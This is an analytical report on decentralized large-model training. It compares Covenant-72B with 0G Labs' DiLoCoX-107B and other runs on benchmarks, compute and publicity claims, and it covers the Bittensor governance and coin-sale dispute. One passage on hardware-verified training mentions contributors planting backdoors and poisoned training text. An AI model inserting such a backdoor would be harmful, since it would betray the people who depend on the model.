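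A later paper, *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), found larger penalties for SparseLoCo. It presents a competing method in which copies of a model exchange values with a changing selection of other copies. In its tests with 551 million parameters and 11 billion tokens, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.63, while SparseLoCo reached 2.71 with 8 copies, 2.74 with 16 and 2.78 with 32. SparseLoCo's perplexity was therefore about 8% higher than ordinary training's with 8 copies and about 16% higher with 32.

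However, their set-up was unusual for SparseLoCo. The copies exchanged data after every step, which gives up one of the method's two savings, and they sent values at full precision. The 16% may therefore not hold for Covenant-72B, but the results suggest that the penalty depends heavily on the settings and the number of copies. Careless testing of a rival method is a less likely explanation than usual, because Cagnasso and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and one of them, Eugene Belilovsky, also co-wrote the SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B papers.

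### The chat model

Covenant AI also tested the version it had fine-tuned for conversation. These tests include some in which the model has to write an answer. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems in words, and MATH of competition problems. IFEval checks whether the model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, MuSR asks for conclusions from long stories, and MMLU-Pro is a harder MMLU with up to ten options per question. Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat*, the model card, lists the same scores as the technical report:

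| | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | Llama-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| GSM8K | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| MuSR | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

Covenant-72B-Chat has the best scores on IFEval and MATH. K2-Chat is ahead of it on nine of the 13 tests in the full list, with leads of about 15 points on GSM8K and BBH. On MuSR, Covenant-72B-Chat scores slightly below even the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which got 40.2.

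It is odd for a model to lead on competition mathematics and trail so far on school arithmetic, but the scoring may partly explain it. The GSM8K figures use a strict rule that accepts an answer only in the expected format, so a model can solve a problem and still get no credit. The Llama 2 models were at a different disadvantage. Lidin and colleagues tested them without their chat format because it didn't work with the way the test presents its examples.

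The chat scores are also weaker evidence about decentralized training than the base model's scores. Covenant AI did the fine-tuning centrally, on data that included mathematics and instruction following, the areas where the model leads. A high IFEval score is probably due more to that data than to the 6,190 rounds of decentralized training that preceded it.

The technical report also includes sample conversations. In one, the model correctly adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 (2,418). In another, it writes four bullet points of 12 to 18 words each, as requested. Lidin and colleagues selected the examples, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

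### Against newer open models

K2 and Llama 2 were reasonable choices for checking a training method, but they are old models. LLM360's successor to K2 gives a more current comparison. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes this 70-billion-parameter model, whose layers have the same dimensions as Covenant-72B's. The models differ mainly in their training. K2-V2 was pre-trained on about 12 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Covenant-72B, and was then trained in further stages on long documents, reasoning and tool use.

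After those stages, K2-V2 scored 94.7 on MATH and up to 93.6 on GSM8K, compared with 26.3 and 63.9 for Covenant-72B-Chat. The conditions differed, because K2-V2 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, while Covenant AI had left reasoning examples out of its fine-tuning data and trained on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens.

K2-V2's extra pre-training text doesn't seem to explain most of the gap in arithmetic. At the end of pre-training, K2-V2 scored between 63 and 68 on GSM8K with ordinary prompts. That is close to Covenant-72B-Chat's score, although Covenant-72B-Chat had already been fine-tuned. Most of K2-V2's improvement came afterwards, from additional stages of training that Covenant-72B never had. Covenant AI could, in principle, still give its model that training.

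Newer models of roughly similar size are also far ahead on knowledge and reasoning. The model card Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* lists these scores on MMLU-Pro, where Covenant-72B-Chat got 40.9:

| Model | Parameters | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128B | 81.2 |
| Solar Open | 102B, of which 12B work on each token | 80.4 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250B, of which 15B work on each token | 86.2 |

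Both Solar models are mixtures of experts, so they need much less computing per token than their size suggests. Upstage reports about 12 trillion pre-training tokens for Solar Open 2, which comes to roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP counting only the parameters in use. That is a little over twice Covenant-72B's total, though it leaves out everything after pre-training, which can be substantial. Twice the computing can't by itself account for more than double the score. Much of the gap between Covenant-72B and current models comes from its design, its data and its lack of reasoning training. Covenant AI could change all three without changing how the peers communicate.

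### Outside checks and actual use

All of the Covenant-72B scores above come from its developers, and no one else appears to have published an evaluation. The main tests would be fairly easy to repeat because the weights are free to download and use, Lidin and colleagues list the test software versions, and the model fits on a single B200 GPU, taking up about 145 GB at 16 bits per weight.

The weights have attracted little use so far, at least on Hugging Face, where Covenant AI published them. In late May 2026, the chat model's page showed 68 downloads in the previous month, and the base model had 51 likes. No company on the site's list of hosting services was running the chat model for customers, so anyone who wanted to try it had to find the hardware. The base model's settings file, *generation_config.json*, shows that Covenant AI had to correct swapped markers for the start and end of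 a text, an error that can stop a model from ending its answers properly.

In June, the Hugging Face page for Lidin and colleagues' report linked to five models but no datasets or applications. The five probably include Covenant AI's two models, and some of the others may be unmodified copies. One user's copy of Covenant-72B-Chat was downloaded four times in a month that summer, and a copy of Covenant AI's base model was downloaded twice. These counts exclude anyone who obtained the weights elsewhere or runs them privately.

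## Checking 0G Labs' claim to an earlier and larger model

0G hasn't released the model that it says came before Covenant-72B, so outsiders can't test it the way anyone with a large enough GPU can download and test Covenant-72B. The claim rests on the research paper in which China Mobile and 0G describe the experiment.

In its press release of 24 March 2026, 0G Labs called this model, DiLoCoX-107B, the largest decentralized AI model on record, and said it was 48% larger than Covenant-72B and eight months earlier. The size figure is right to within rounding. The eight-month figure is slightly too short, because 0G dated the training to July 2025, when it announced it on The Defiant, but the DiLoCoX paper had already reported the results in June. Jake Salerno, a 0G vice-president, used the June date in DL Research's interview *0G Labs VP on making decentralised AI a public good* and claimed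 a lead of nine months, which is the gap between the two papers. 0G's experiment came first by any measure, because Covenant AI didn't start its run until September 2025.

The March release also describes the research as "peer-reviewed" and published on arXiv. arXiv does not peer-review the papers it hosts, and the paper names no journal or conference that accepted it.

Six of the paper's nine authors, including the first, work for a China Mobile software company in Suzhou, and the other three are from 0G. 0G Labs' original announcement, *Beyond Centralized Limits*, called the method the brainchild of the company's chief executive, its technology chief and "other leading experts", which seems to give China Mobile a little less credit than it deserves.

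### How DiLoCoX works

DiLoCoX is a version of DiLoCo for clusters that have fast networks inside them and slow links between them. The researchers at China Mobile and 0G illustrate the effect of slow links with a 100-billion-parameter model on three clusters, linked at 1 gigabit per second. Exchanging pseudo-gradients at 32 bits would move 533 GB per round and take 1.18 hours. If each inner step takes a second, a round of 500 steps takes just over eight minutes, so the GPUs would be idle nearly 90% of the time.

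The model is also too big for one GPU, and OpenDiLoCo, the earlier open-source version of DiLoCo, requires each GPU to hold the whole model. Like IOTA, DiLoCoX divides the model's layers into stages and puts each stage on a different GPU. Each GPU averages its pseudo-gradients with those from GPUs that hold the same stage in other copies of the model, so it handles only its own layers.

DiLoCoX keeps DiLoCo's two optimizers and divides both among the GPUs along with the layers. OpenDiLoCo instead puts the second optimizer, which updates the shared model, on one GPU per machine, so that GPU needs more memory than the others.

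To avoid waiting for the network, the GPUs start the next round while the last round's pseudo-gradients are still on their way. At the end of round t they apply the average from round t − 1:

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t−1))

Here Δ is the average pseudo-gradient and OuterOpt is the optimizer with momentum. If an exchange takes less time than a round, the GPUs never have to stop. However, every update is one round out of date. The team assumes this does little harm because pseudo-gradients change slowly from one round to the next.

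*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* had already combined overlapping exchanges with training and 4-bit values in January 2025. In its smallest test, with 35 million parameters, the combination reached a loss of 3.53, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) extended the overlap to a whole round in February.

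The last part is compression. The update for one block of parameters is a matrix, and an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries. DiLoCoX approximates it as the product of two thinner matrices, 8,192 by 2,048 and 2,048 by 8,192. The shared dimension, 2,048, is the rank. The two thinner matrices have 34 million entries between them, which halves the data, and the approximation is good if the original matrix is fairly repetitive. Storing each entry in 4 bits instead of 16 then cuts the remaining data to a quarter. As in SparseLoCo, an error-feedback store keeps what the compression lost. The team decided against SparseLoCo's method of sending only the largest entries, because their positions take up space and the standard averaging software can't add up lists with different positions.

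The compression also adapts during training. The team expects updates to become more repetitive, so the software measures the rank of the average updates over the last five rounds and compresses harder as it falls. It then changes the number of inner steps, H, according to this formula, where r is the rank and the subscript 1 marks the starting values:

H(t) = H₁ × (r₁ − r(t)) / r₁

The formula can't be right as printed. If the rank hasn't changed, it gives zero inner steps, and if the rank has fallen by a tenth, it cuts a round from 125 steps to about 12. The team probably meant H₁ × r(t) / r₁, which would shorten the rounds gradually as the amount of data to send fell.

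In its March post, 0G says the paper proves mathematically that the delay has a negligible effect. The proof is weaker than that. It limits how slowly the model can converge, using a quantity ω² for the share of an update that compression may lose, and the team concludes that compression is nearly harmless as ω² approaches zero. Its formula is:

ω² = 1 − (r/d) × 2^(−q)

The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem. With rank r = 2,048, matrix width d = 8,192 and q = 4 bits, ω² is 0.98, close to the worst possible value. The formula also gives a larger loss for more bits, which is backwards, and the final bound has no separate term for the delay.

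### What the team ran

The team took the design of Qwen1.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and removed two of its 80 layers to save memory. They trained the resulting model on 20 machines with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs each, 160 in total. Nvidia made the A800, a version of its 2020 A100 chip, for the Chinese market.

The team simulated the slow network by using Linux's traffic-control software to limit the machines to 1 gigabit per second for "data parallelism", the averaging between copies of the model. The team doesn't report a limit on the traffic between stages, which is harder to send over the internet. It also doesn't report any added delay or machines dropping out.

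The training text was WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles, and the run lasted 4,000 steps. With 125 steps per round at the start, that would be about 32 rounds, compared with 6,190 for Covenant-72B. These were the results, with perplexity calculated from the loss:

| Method | Loss | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.90 | 49 | 10.4 |
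| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 56 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 63 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 67 | 3,728 |
| CocktailSGD | 5.23 | 187 | 2,427 |

CocktailSGD is an earlier method that compresses heavily but exchanges data after every step. OpenDiLoCo ran out of memory.

The middle rows show that exchanging rarely and overlapping the exchanges made training 112 times faster than the ordinary method, and that compression multiplied the speed by a further 3.2. Compression also caused most of the increase in loss, since removing it lowered the loss by 0.18. Removing the overlap lowered the loss by only 0.05 but reduced the speed by 41%.

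The results were similar in a smaller experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. DiLoCoX reached a loss of 4.27, compared with 4.06 for ordinary training, and ran 32 times faster. OpenDiLoCo's loss was much higher, at 5.37, but the team had set it to exchange data every 500 steps to match DiLoCoX's total traffic. It therefore made only eight exchanges in the 4,000-step run, so the comparison is weak evidence of how OpenDiLoCo would do in a long run.

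The team doesn't give the number of tokens per step, but the speed of ordinary training gives a rough upper limit. In about the slowest case, the full 32-bit gradient would cross a single 1-gigabit link twice per step, which takes a little under two hours. At 10.4 tokens per second, that allows about 71,000 tokens per step, or 285 million over the run. This assumes the speed test used the same batch size as training. Even allowing for an inefficient network, the model probably trained on a few hundred million tokens at most, which DiLoCoX could have processed in a day or two. Covenant-72B trained on thousands of times as many tokens.

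### Is the damage negligible?

The team describes the harm to the model as negligible. In its March post, 0G puts DiLoCoX's loss 7.7% above that of ordinary training. But a percentage difference in loss is hard to interpret, because loss is a logarithm. The 0.30 gap in loss means perplexity was 35% higher, 67 instead of 49. In SparseLoCo's largest controlled test, a much longer run, the gap was 0.02.

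The gap might well shrink in a longer run, as SparseLoCo's seems to. But there is a more basic problem: neither 107-billion-parameter model had learned much. DiLoCo's 150-million-parameter models reached a perplexity of about 15, although on different text. With ordinary training, the 107-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.90 and the 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 4.06, so making the model about 80 times larger barely helped. This comparison is rough too, because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The larger model had about a thousand parameters for every word in its training collection, which was too little text for it to benefit much from its size.

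### What "357 times" measures

The speed-up of 357 is the measured ratio of 3,728 tokens per second to 10.4. But nobody would use the slower method on such a link, because training on 1.1 trillion tokens at that speed would take more than 3,000 years. DiLoCoX was 1.5 times as fast as CocktailSGD, which was also designed for slow networks. The paper gives this ratio as 1.35, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. 0G's March post lists CocktailSGD's speed as not available, although the paper reports it.

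Ordinary training on a fast network would also be a useful comparison. If the 160 GPUs ran at 40% of their rated speed, about what INTELLECT-1's achieved, they would process around 31,000 tokens per second, eight times as many as with DiLoCoX. DiLoCoX ran them at only about 5%. The network may not be the main reason, because a small batch spread over a long chain of stages also leaves GPUs waiting for work. Either way, a fast cluster should have trained the same model much sooner and with a lower loss.

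In its March press releases, 0G claimed 357 times better "communication efficiency", and the March post still said so in June 2026. By August, 0G had changed this to "training throughput", which is correct.

The paper's settings imply a 1,000-fold reduction in communication compared with ordinary 16-bit training. Exchanging every 125 steps contributes a factor of 125, the lower rank a factor of 2 and the 4-bit values a factor of 4. 0G's post attributes the whole reduction to compression. Calculated the same way as the 1,000-fold figure, Covenant AI's reduction was about 2,200-fold. The post's comparison table instead lists 357 for 0G and 146 for Covenant-72B, but 357 is a ratio of training speeds and 146 is a ratio of file sizes.

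### The same method at Covenant's scale

At 3,728 tokens per second, DiLoCoX would need 9.4 years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B trained on. A full set of 20 Covenant peers, also with 160 GPUs, processed 236 million tokens in a round of 21 minutes and 10 seconds. That is about 186,000 tokens per second, or 50 times DiLoCoX's speed. With the actual average of 16.9 peers, Covenant would be about 42 times as fast. Interruptions would lower the figure for the whole run, perhaps to about 24 times if pre-training really took 145 days.

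Most of the difference comes from the hardware and the model sizes rather than the training methods. A B200 has about seven times the rated speed of an A800, and each token takes 1.5 times as much computing in 0G's larger model. The remaining factor of nearly five is there because the Covenant peers kept their GPUs busier, which may be partly due to their much larger batches. 0G's team also had less reason to tune its system for a long run, because it wasn't trying to finish a model.

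### What 0G can fairly claim

0G was still the first to publish an experiment applying DiLoCo-style training to a model with more than 100 billion parameters. The loss kept falling and the method, DiLoCoX, stayed stable for 4,000 steps. It ran on GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, whereas each Covenant peer had to hold the whole model.

The company has also acknowledged the limits of its experiment in places. Heinrich called DiLoCoX "both a proof of concept and a statement of intent" in July 2025. In the March 2026 post, the company says the experiment was a proof of concept on a simulated network. It also calls Covenant-72B "a genuine milestone" and notes that people can download it.

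0G Labs' announcements claimed much more than the paper shows. Its March release said the research had demonstrated the speed-up across "ordinary 1 Gbps internet connections". Its original announcement called the model the first "globally distributed" one of its size and promised "full transparency into data, weights, and convergence history". The paper doesn't report that any of the machines were in different cities or countries, and the team had to slow the network down, which suggests that the machines shared a fast one. The paper also contains no cost figures to support the company's claim of a 95% cost saving. MEXC's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), a reposted news article, attributes that figure to Forbes.

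### The public retraining

0G responded to the missing model by announcing that it would train DiLoCoX-107B again, in public. According to MEXC, the work was under way by 25 March 2026, and 0G had promised to release the weights, checkpoints and benchmark results. *0G Retrains 107B Model in Public*, a BeInCrypto article, adds that the company planned to document each stage, including where the data came from and how the loss changed. 0G also promised newer data, a longer training run and "open community participation".

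That would answer most of the objections to the first experiment. But in August 2026 the March post's answer to whether people could download the model was still "Not yet", and 0G doesn't appear to have published any weights or benchmark scores for it since. The first system's speed would be a serious obstacle. It would have processed about 82 billion tokens if it had run without a break from 24 March to early December, which is 7% of Covenant-72B's total. Training a model worth comparing with Covenant-72B would take many more GPUs, or much faster ones.

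### Proving the work with hardware

0G says it will prove that each contributor to the new run trained properly. It plans to use trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor in which a program runs in encrypted form, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. In the process that 0G Labs' *Why verification matters for decentralized AI training* describes, a customer specifies the model, data and settings, and contributors bid for the work. Each contributor trains inside a TEE, which produces a signed statement of which program ran on which data and with what result. The other machines check that statement before they apply the update. 0G's network stores the checkpoints and the history of updates, and its blockchain records how they relate to each other.

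This would address some of Gauntlet's weaknesses. A peer could no longer copy someone else's update or skip its own training, and a contributor who could run only the approved program on the approved data couldn't add a backdoor. But the hardware wouldn't detect a backdoor already in the training text, and contributors couldn't improve the method as they can under Gauntlet. Everyone would also have to trust the chip makers, as 0G acknowledges. It presents TEEs as a way to supplement financial incentives rather than replace them.

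0G Labs puts the slowdown at less than 10%, citing features of Intel and AMD processors. But language models train mostly on GPUs, which need their own protected mode. Nvidia introduced this mode with the H100, a generation after the A800, so requiring it would exclude many older and cheaper chips. 0G Labs also wrongly says that Bittensor's contributors lose their stake for poor work. Under Gauntlet, a poor update lowers a peer's score and pay but doesn't put its stake at risk.

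0G's statements conflict on whether it has already used the system. In a press release of 27 March, 0G Labs (2026) called the retraining the first large-scale use of the system, so the original model can't have used it. Around the start of April, however, Salerno told DL Research that 0G had launched a 107-billion-parameter model "built through verified decentralised training", although the paper describes no such verification.

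### The model 0G did release

In May 2026 0G released a different model, 0GM-1.0-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are used for each token. 0G Labs' *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (2026) describes it as the first model the company has trained, deployed and served on its own system. That description is odd if DiLoCoX-107B counts as a finished model, though 0G never offered that model as a service.

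The new model is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, as both 0G and Featherless AI's *0GM-1.0-35B-A3B-0427* (2026), a hosting company's listing, make clear. 0G's announcement also says that "pre-training" took place on its decentralized network. Alibaba had already pre-trained the base model, so at most 0G did some further training of that kind. 0G published these scores:

| Test | 0GM-1.0 | Qwen 3.6 35B | Covenant-72B |
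|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.6 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 83.3 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 96.8 | 96.7 | 70.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 51.8 |

The large lead over Covenant-72B comes almost entirely from Alibaba's work. Fine-tuning added less than two points on every test except AIME, where the gain amounts to four more correct answers out of 30. These results are not evidence about pre-training over slow links.

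The last column is more useful because it gives a competitor's test results for Covenant-72B. The MMLU-Pro score is within a point of the 40.9 that Covenant AI reported for its chat model. On GSM8K, 0G's figure is 7 points higher than Covenant AI's 63.9, which fits the suspicion that a strict answer format had lowered the model's earlier score.

In July the 0G Foundation listed another 35-billion-parameter variant, which uses a second, smaller model to steer which words it generates. It was not the promised 107-billion-parameter model either.

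### Who holds which record

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* also claimed a record, calling the 40-billion-parameter Consilience run the largest ever in both model size and data. Epoch AI named Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research as examples of developers who had trained models over the internet, but didn't mention 0G. Lidin and colleagues limited their claim to collaborative runs spread around the world. DiLoCoX-107B doesn't contradict that claim, because it wasn't open to outside contributors and hasn't been shown to be spread out.

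A newer run does better by 0G's own criteria. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a 100-billion-parameter model that Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, trained in 2026 on 48 separate A100s in five American data centers. The GPUs communicated over real internet links, including for traffic between the model's 16 stages, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second. Macrocosmos made this possible by shrinking each transfer between stages from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. The system processed about 9,000 tokens per second during training, eight times as many per GPU as DiLoCoX on chips with the same rated speed. It spent about 18% of its time synchronizing.

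Orion-100B isn't a finished model either. Macrocosmos stopped training after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, and it chose all the machines itself. Cruz says opening the system to strangers will come later. He criticizes Covenant's version of openness because almost nobody can supply eight B200s at around $50 an hour, while an A100 for Orion costs as little as $1.25.

The most open of the runs trained a much smaller model, the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained it over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second, with 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Covenant-72B remains the largest open run, though not the first, since Templar had already trained smaller models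 that way.

By parameters alone, 0G keeps its record. Orion-100B is the largest model in the table to have trained over real internet links, and Covenant-72B leads in computing, in the size of an open run and in the size of the released model. Consilience is slightly ahead of Covenant-72B in reported tokens, but the uncertainty in Covenant's count is larger than the difference. The FLOP figures use the same rule as before:

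| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Real internet links | Open to anyone | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10B | 1T | 0.6 × 10²³ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consilience (2025) | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | Yes | No | Yes |
| DiLoCoX-107B (June 2025) | 107B | A few hundred million at most (estimate) | Under 3 × 10²⁰ (estimate) | No, simulated | No | No |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72.7B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes, with eight B200s | Yes |
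| Orion-100B (2026) | 100B | 1.1B | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes, between data centers | No | None announced |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6B | 500B | 2.6 × 10²² | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

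## Finding out who controlled the run

Covenant-72B made Bittensor briefly famous and its coins much more valuable. The network's main coin, TAO, rose about 90% in March 2026, which the crypto news outlet Unchained (2026) attributes to the model. According to *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026), Templar's own coin ranked third by value among those of the network's 128 subnets after news of the run spread. In April the company behind the model left the network, and its founder accused one of Bittensor's co-founders of still running it.

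### What Huang said about the model

Part of the excitement came from the All-In Podcast of 19 March, which press accounts describe differently. In StationLM's machine transcript, *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), a host told Huang that a crypto project called Bittensor Subnet 3 had trained a 4-billion-parameter Llama model on spare computing power from "random people". Huang replied, "Our modern version of folding at home," referring to Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers. When the host asked whether he expected AI computing to become decentralized, Huang said the world needs both proprietary and open models, without mentioning Bittensor or decentralized training.

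The remark is friendly, but it is hardly the endorsement of decentralized training that 0G described. The comparison is also loose, because Folding@home's volunteers work on separate pieces of a problem with whatever computer they own, while Covenant's peers earned money, needed eight B200s each and had to merge their work into one model every round. The host's figure of 4 billion parameters was also wrong, unless it is an error in the automatic transcript.

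The host who asked the question was probably Palihapitiya. StationLM identifies speakers only by letter, but TAO Daily's *Bittensor Ecosystem Recap* (2026), published the day after the episode, names him. BlockBeats' *Huang Renxun's latest podcast transcript* (2026), an English version of a Chinese translation, attributes the question to his co-host David Sacks, but its speaker names are unreliable. It attributes one question to David Friedberg, for example, though in StationLM's version Huang addresses the person who asked it as "Brad", presumably the investor Brad Gerstner. TAO Daily also reports that TAO's 17% jump took its price to nearly $300 and that daily trading volume rose 90% to $645 million.

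### Dare's accusations and Steeves's answers

On the evening of 9 April, Dare posted a statement on X calling Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie" and the network "decentralization theatre". Changes to Bittensor's software need signatures from members of a group of three called the triumvirate. Dare said Steeves controlled this group in practice and made changes whenever he chose.

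Steeves replied the next day on X and on Discord, the chat service that Bittensor's community uses. These are the accusations and his answers, as The Block and TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) report them:

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves controls the triumvirate | None in his point-by-point reply |
| He suspended payments to Covenant AI's three subnets | He can't suspend payments. He sold some of his holdings of the subnets' coins, which affected payments as anyone's sale would |
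| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability. Dare remained a moderator |
| He declared the subnets' infrastructure obsolete on his own authority | He wasn't sure what this meant. Dare had himself declared his Discord channel obsolete |
| He timed large, visible coin sales to put pressure on Covenant AI | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he can't avoid being visible |

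Both men agree that Steeves restricted Dare's moderation and sold coins, but they disagree about his motives and how much the sales mattered.

Another subnet owner, who goes by Fish, took Steeves's side. Fish said Steeves built the first versions of Templar and Grail, found developers for Dare, gave him startup money and handed over Templar's owner key for free. He also said the recent sales were roughly 5% of Steeves's holdings and thought Dare had wildly overreacted. Fish isn't neutral, because his own subnet depends on Bittensor's reputation. If he is right, Dare owed Steeves a lot, and Covenant AI depended on Steeves from the beginning.

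Gaspar, a strategist at the crypto trading firm FalconX, writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations. That is too generous, because Steeves's reply didn't address the main one. Gaspar also mentions a finding that AI wrote Dare's whole statement, but that would not affect whether the statement was true. He discloses that he owns a Bittensor data service and would benefit from more interest in the network.

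### The sale and the people left holding the coins

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's statement and traded at around $262 the next day, a total drop of 22%. Covenant AI had meanwhile sold its own holdings. TAO Daily describes two blockchain transfers within hours of the announcement, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, worth about $10 million together.

Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) reports that the company sold 37,000 TAO on the open market. TAO Daily and Gaspar instead describe a sale of subnet coins, which would have brought in about that much TAO. Their version fits better with the subnets' prices, which fell by as much as 40% almost instantly.

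Each subnet's coin trades against TAO in an automated pool. A seller puts subnet coins into the pool and takes TAO out, which lowers the price for the next seller. In the simplest kind of pool, the product of the two amounts stays constant, so a sale that removes 23% of the TAO pays the seller 77% of the original price on average and leaves the price 40% lower for everyone else. Other holders then rushed to sell, and prices fell further. Grail's coin was down 67% at its lowest, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), and TAO Daily cites estimates that subnet coins lost more than $300 million in total value.

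Many holders called the exit a rug pull, the crypto term for a founder who promotes a coin, sells out and abandons the project. The Block quotes criticism that Covenant AI had given its community no warning. TAO Daily found that some harsh critics of the exit accepted part of Dare's argument about governance but thought he should have pressed for reform from inside.

A team with good reasons to leave would also want its money out, so the sale isn't evidence that Dare's accusations were false. But outside investors in his subnets lost the most. They had no part in the quarrel with Steeves, and Covenant AI could have given them notice or sold gradually.

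### Who could change Bittensor's software

Control of upgrades was formally shared. According to Yellow, three members of the Opentensor Foundation, called the triumvirate, propose an upgrade, and a "senate" of the 12 validators with the most stake votes on it. The foundation had managed Bittensor's development from early on. Dare used to work there, so he probably knew how the process worked long before he denounced it.

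A website called Tao Papers appeared the same day as Dare's statement, with internal documents and blockchain records that it attributed to whistleblowers. Its main claim, according to Unchained, is that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers approved them within minutes, with no public discussion.

The count alone is weak evidence, since the lead developer of any software project would start most of its upgrades. The speed of the approvals is more troubling because nobody can review a substantial change in a few minutes, although the other signers might have read the code earlier. The site's timing also suggests some coordination with Dare. Anyone should be able to check the site's claims about signatures against the blockchain's records, but neither Unchained nor Yellow presents the count as its own finding.

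Steeves had already accepted that the arrangement needed replacing. In February 2026, two months before the dispute, he presented a plan to hand the triumvirate's role to a rotating group of leading subnet operators and validators by the end of the year. His plan makes Dare's complaint about the structure harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show whether the specific charges are true.

The software that people use to connect to the network changed hands just before the break. On 2 April, the Opentensor Foundation transferred nine code repositories, including the main programming kit and the command-line tool, to a new organization called Latent 11, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026). BlockEden.xyz argues that the transfer was presented as decentralization but put Bittensor's only client software under one new body. Users can refuse that body's updates,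 but doing so isn't very practical without an alternative client.

### Who set the payments to a subnet

Until February 2025, the 64 validators with the most stake decided how much newly issued TAO each subnet received. Bittensor then based the payments on the price of each subnet's coin. In November 2025, while the Covenant run was in progress, it switched to a system called Taoflow, which based payments on how much TAO people had recently put into a subnet's coin, minus what they had taken out.

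Taoflow makes Steeves's denial plausible. Selling a subnet's coin reduces the subnet's net flow, and a subnet whose net flow is low enough can receive nothing, so a large holder can cut a subnet's income without special powers. But the formula uses a moving average over about 87 days, so one day's sales would normally count for only 1 or 2% of it. If Steeves's sales were as small as he says, they are unlikely to have stopped the payments at once unless other people were also selling or the subnets were already close to the threshold.

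Steeves said he sold because the subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all of their miners' rewards instead of paying them out. Pre-training had ended at least two months earlier, so Subnet 3 may well have been idle. The burning was less unusual than he implied. Gaspar reports that on 16 April, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of miners' rewards and only 20 were burning none. Miners tend to sell what they earn, so burning their rewards improves a subnet's flow and can bring it more TAO.

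Steeves acknowledges that a large holder could reduce a subnet's payments by selling. The triumvirate could also change the payment formula for everyone, as Bittensor did in the middle of the run. If Dare is right that Steeves controlled the triumvirate, Steeves's claim to have no privileges beyond those of an ordinary TAO holder is wrong. But none of the reports describes an upgrade aimed at Covenant AI's subnets. The coin sales and the payments are both on the blockchain, so comparing them could show whether the market explains the loss of income.

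### Who held the stake

Someone with more than half of the stake on a subnet could decide which miners get paid, because validators' scores are weighted by stake. Lui and Sun measured how easy it would be to assemble such a majority, using 6.7 million daily records of stake, rewards and performance covering 121,567 wallets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake.

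Among validators, the group that matters here, the richest 1% held about two thirds of the stake in the typical subnet, which is still very concentrated. The figure for all wallets was higher, at 90%, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need much stake to do their work. A wallet also isn't necessarily one person. An exchange may hold coins for thousands of customers, and one investor may use several wallets.

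Lui and Sun also compared rewards with stake and performance. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 (1 would be a perfect correlation). For miners, the correlation between reward and trust score, which is based on validators' ratings, was only 0.10 to 0.30. Miners with more stake earned more, although their stake had almost no relation to their trust scores. Lui and Sun proposed ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, so that more wallets would have to cooperate to form a majority. A rich holder might get around this cap by splitting the stake among several wallets.

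Their data predate the subnets' own coins, but ownership of those also seems to be concentrated. By May 2026, only about 21% of all TAO was in subnets, and in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the coins in circulation. Gaspar warns that these holders can include a subnet's operators.

### Who was in charge of the training

Dare's complaint was about the network, but the same questions apply to the run that his own company organized:

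| Decision or resource | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Joining the run | Anyone with at least eight B200s or the equivalent |
| Training text | Covenant AI |
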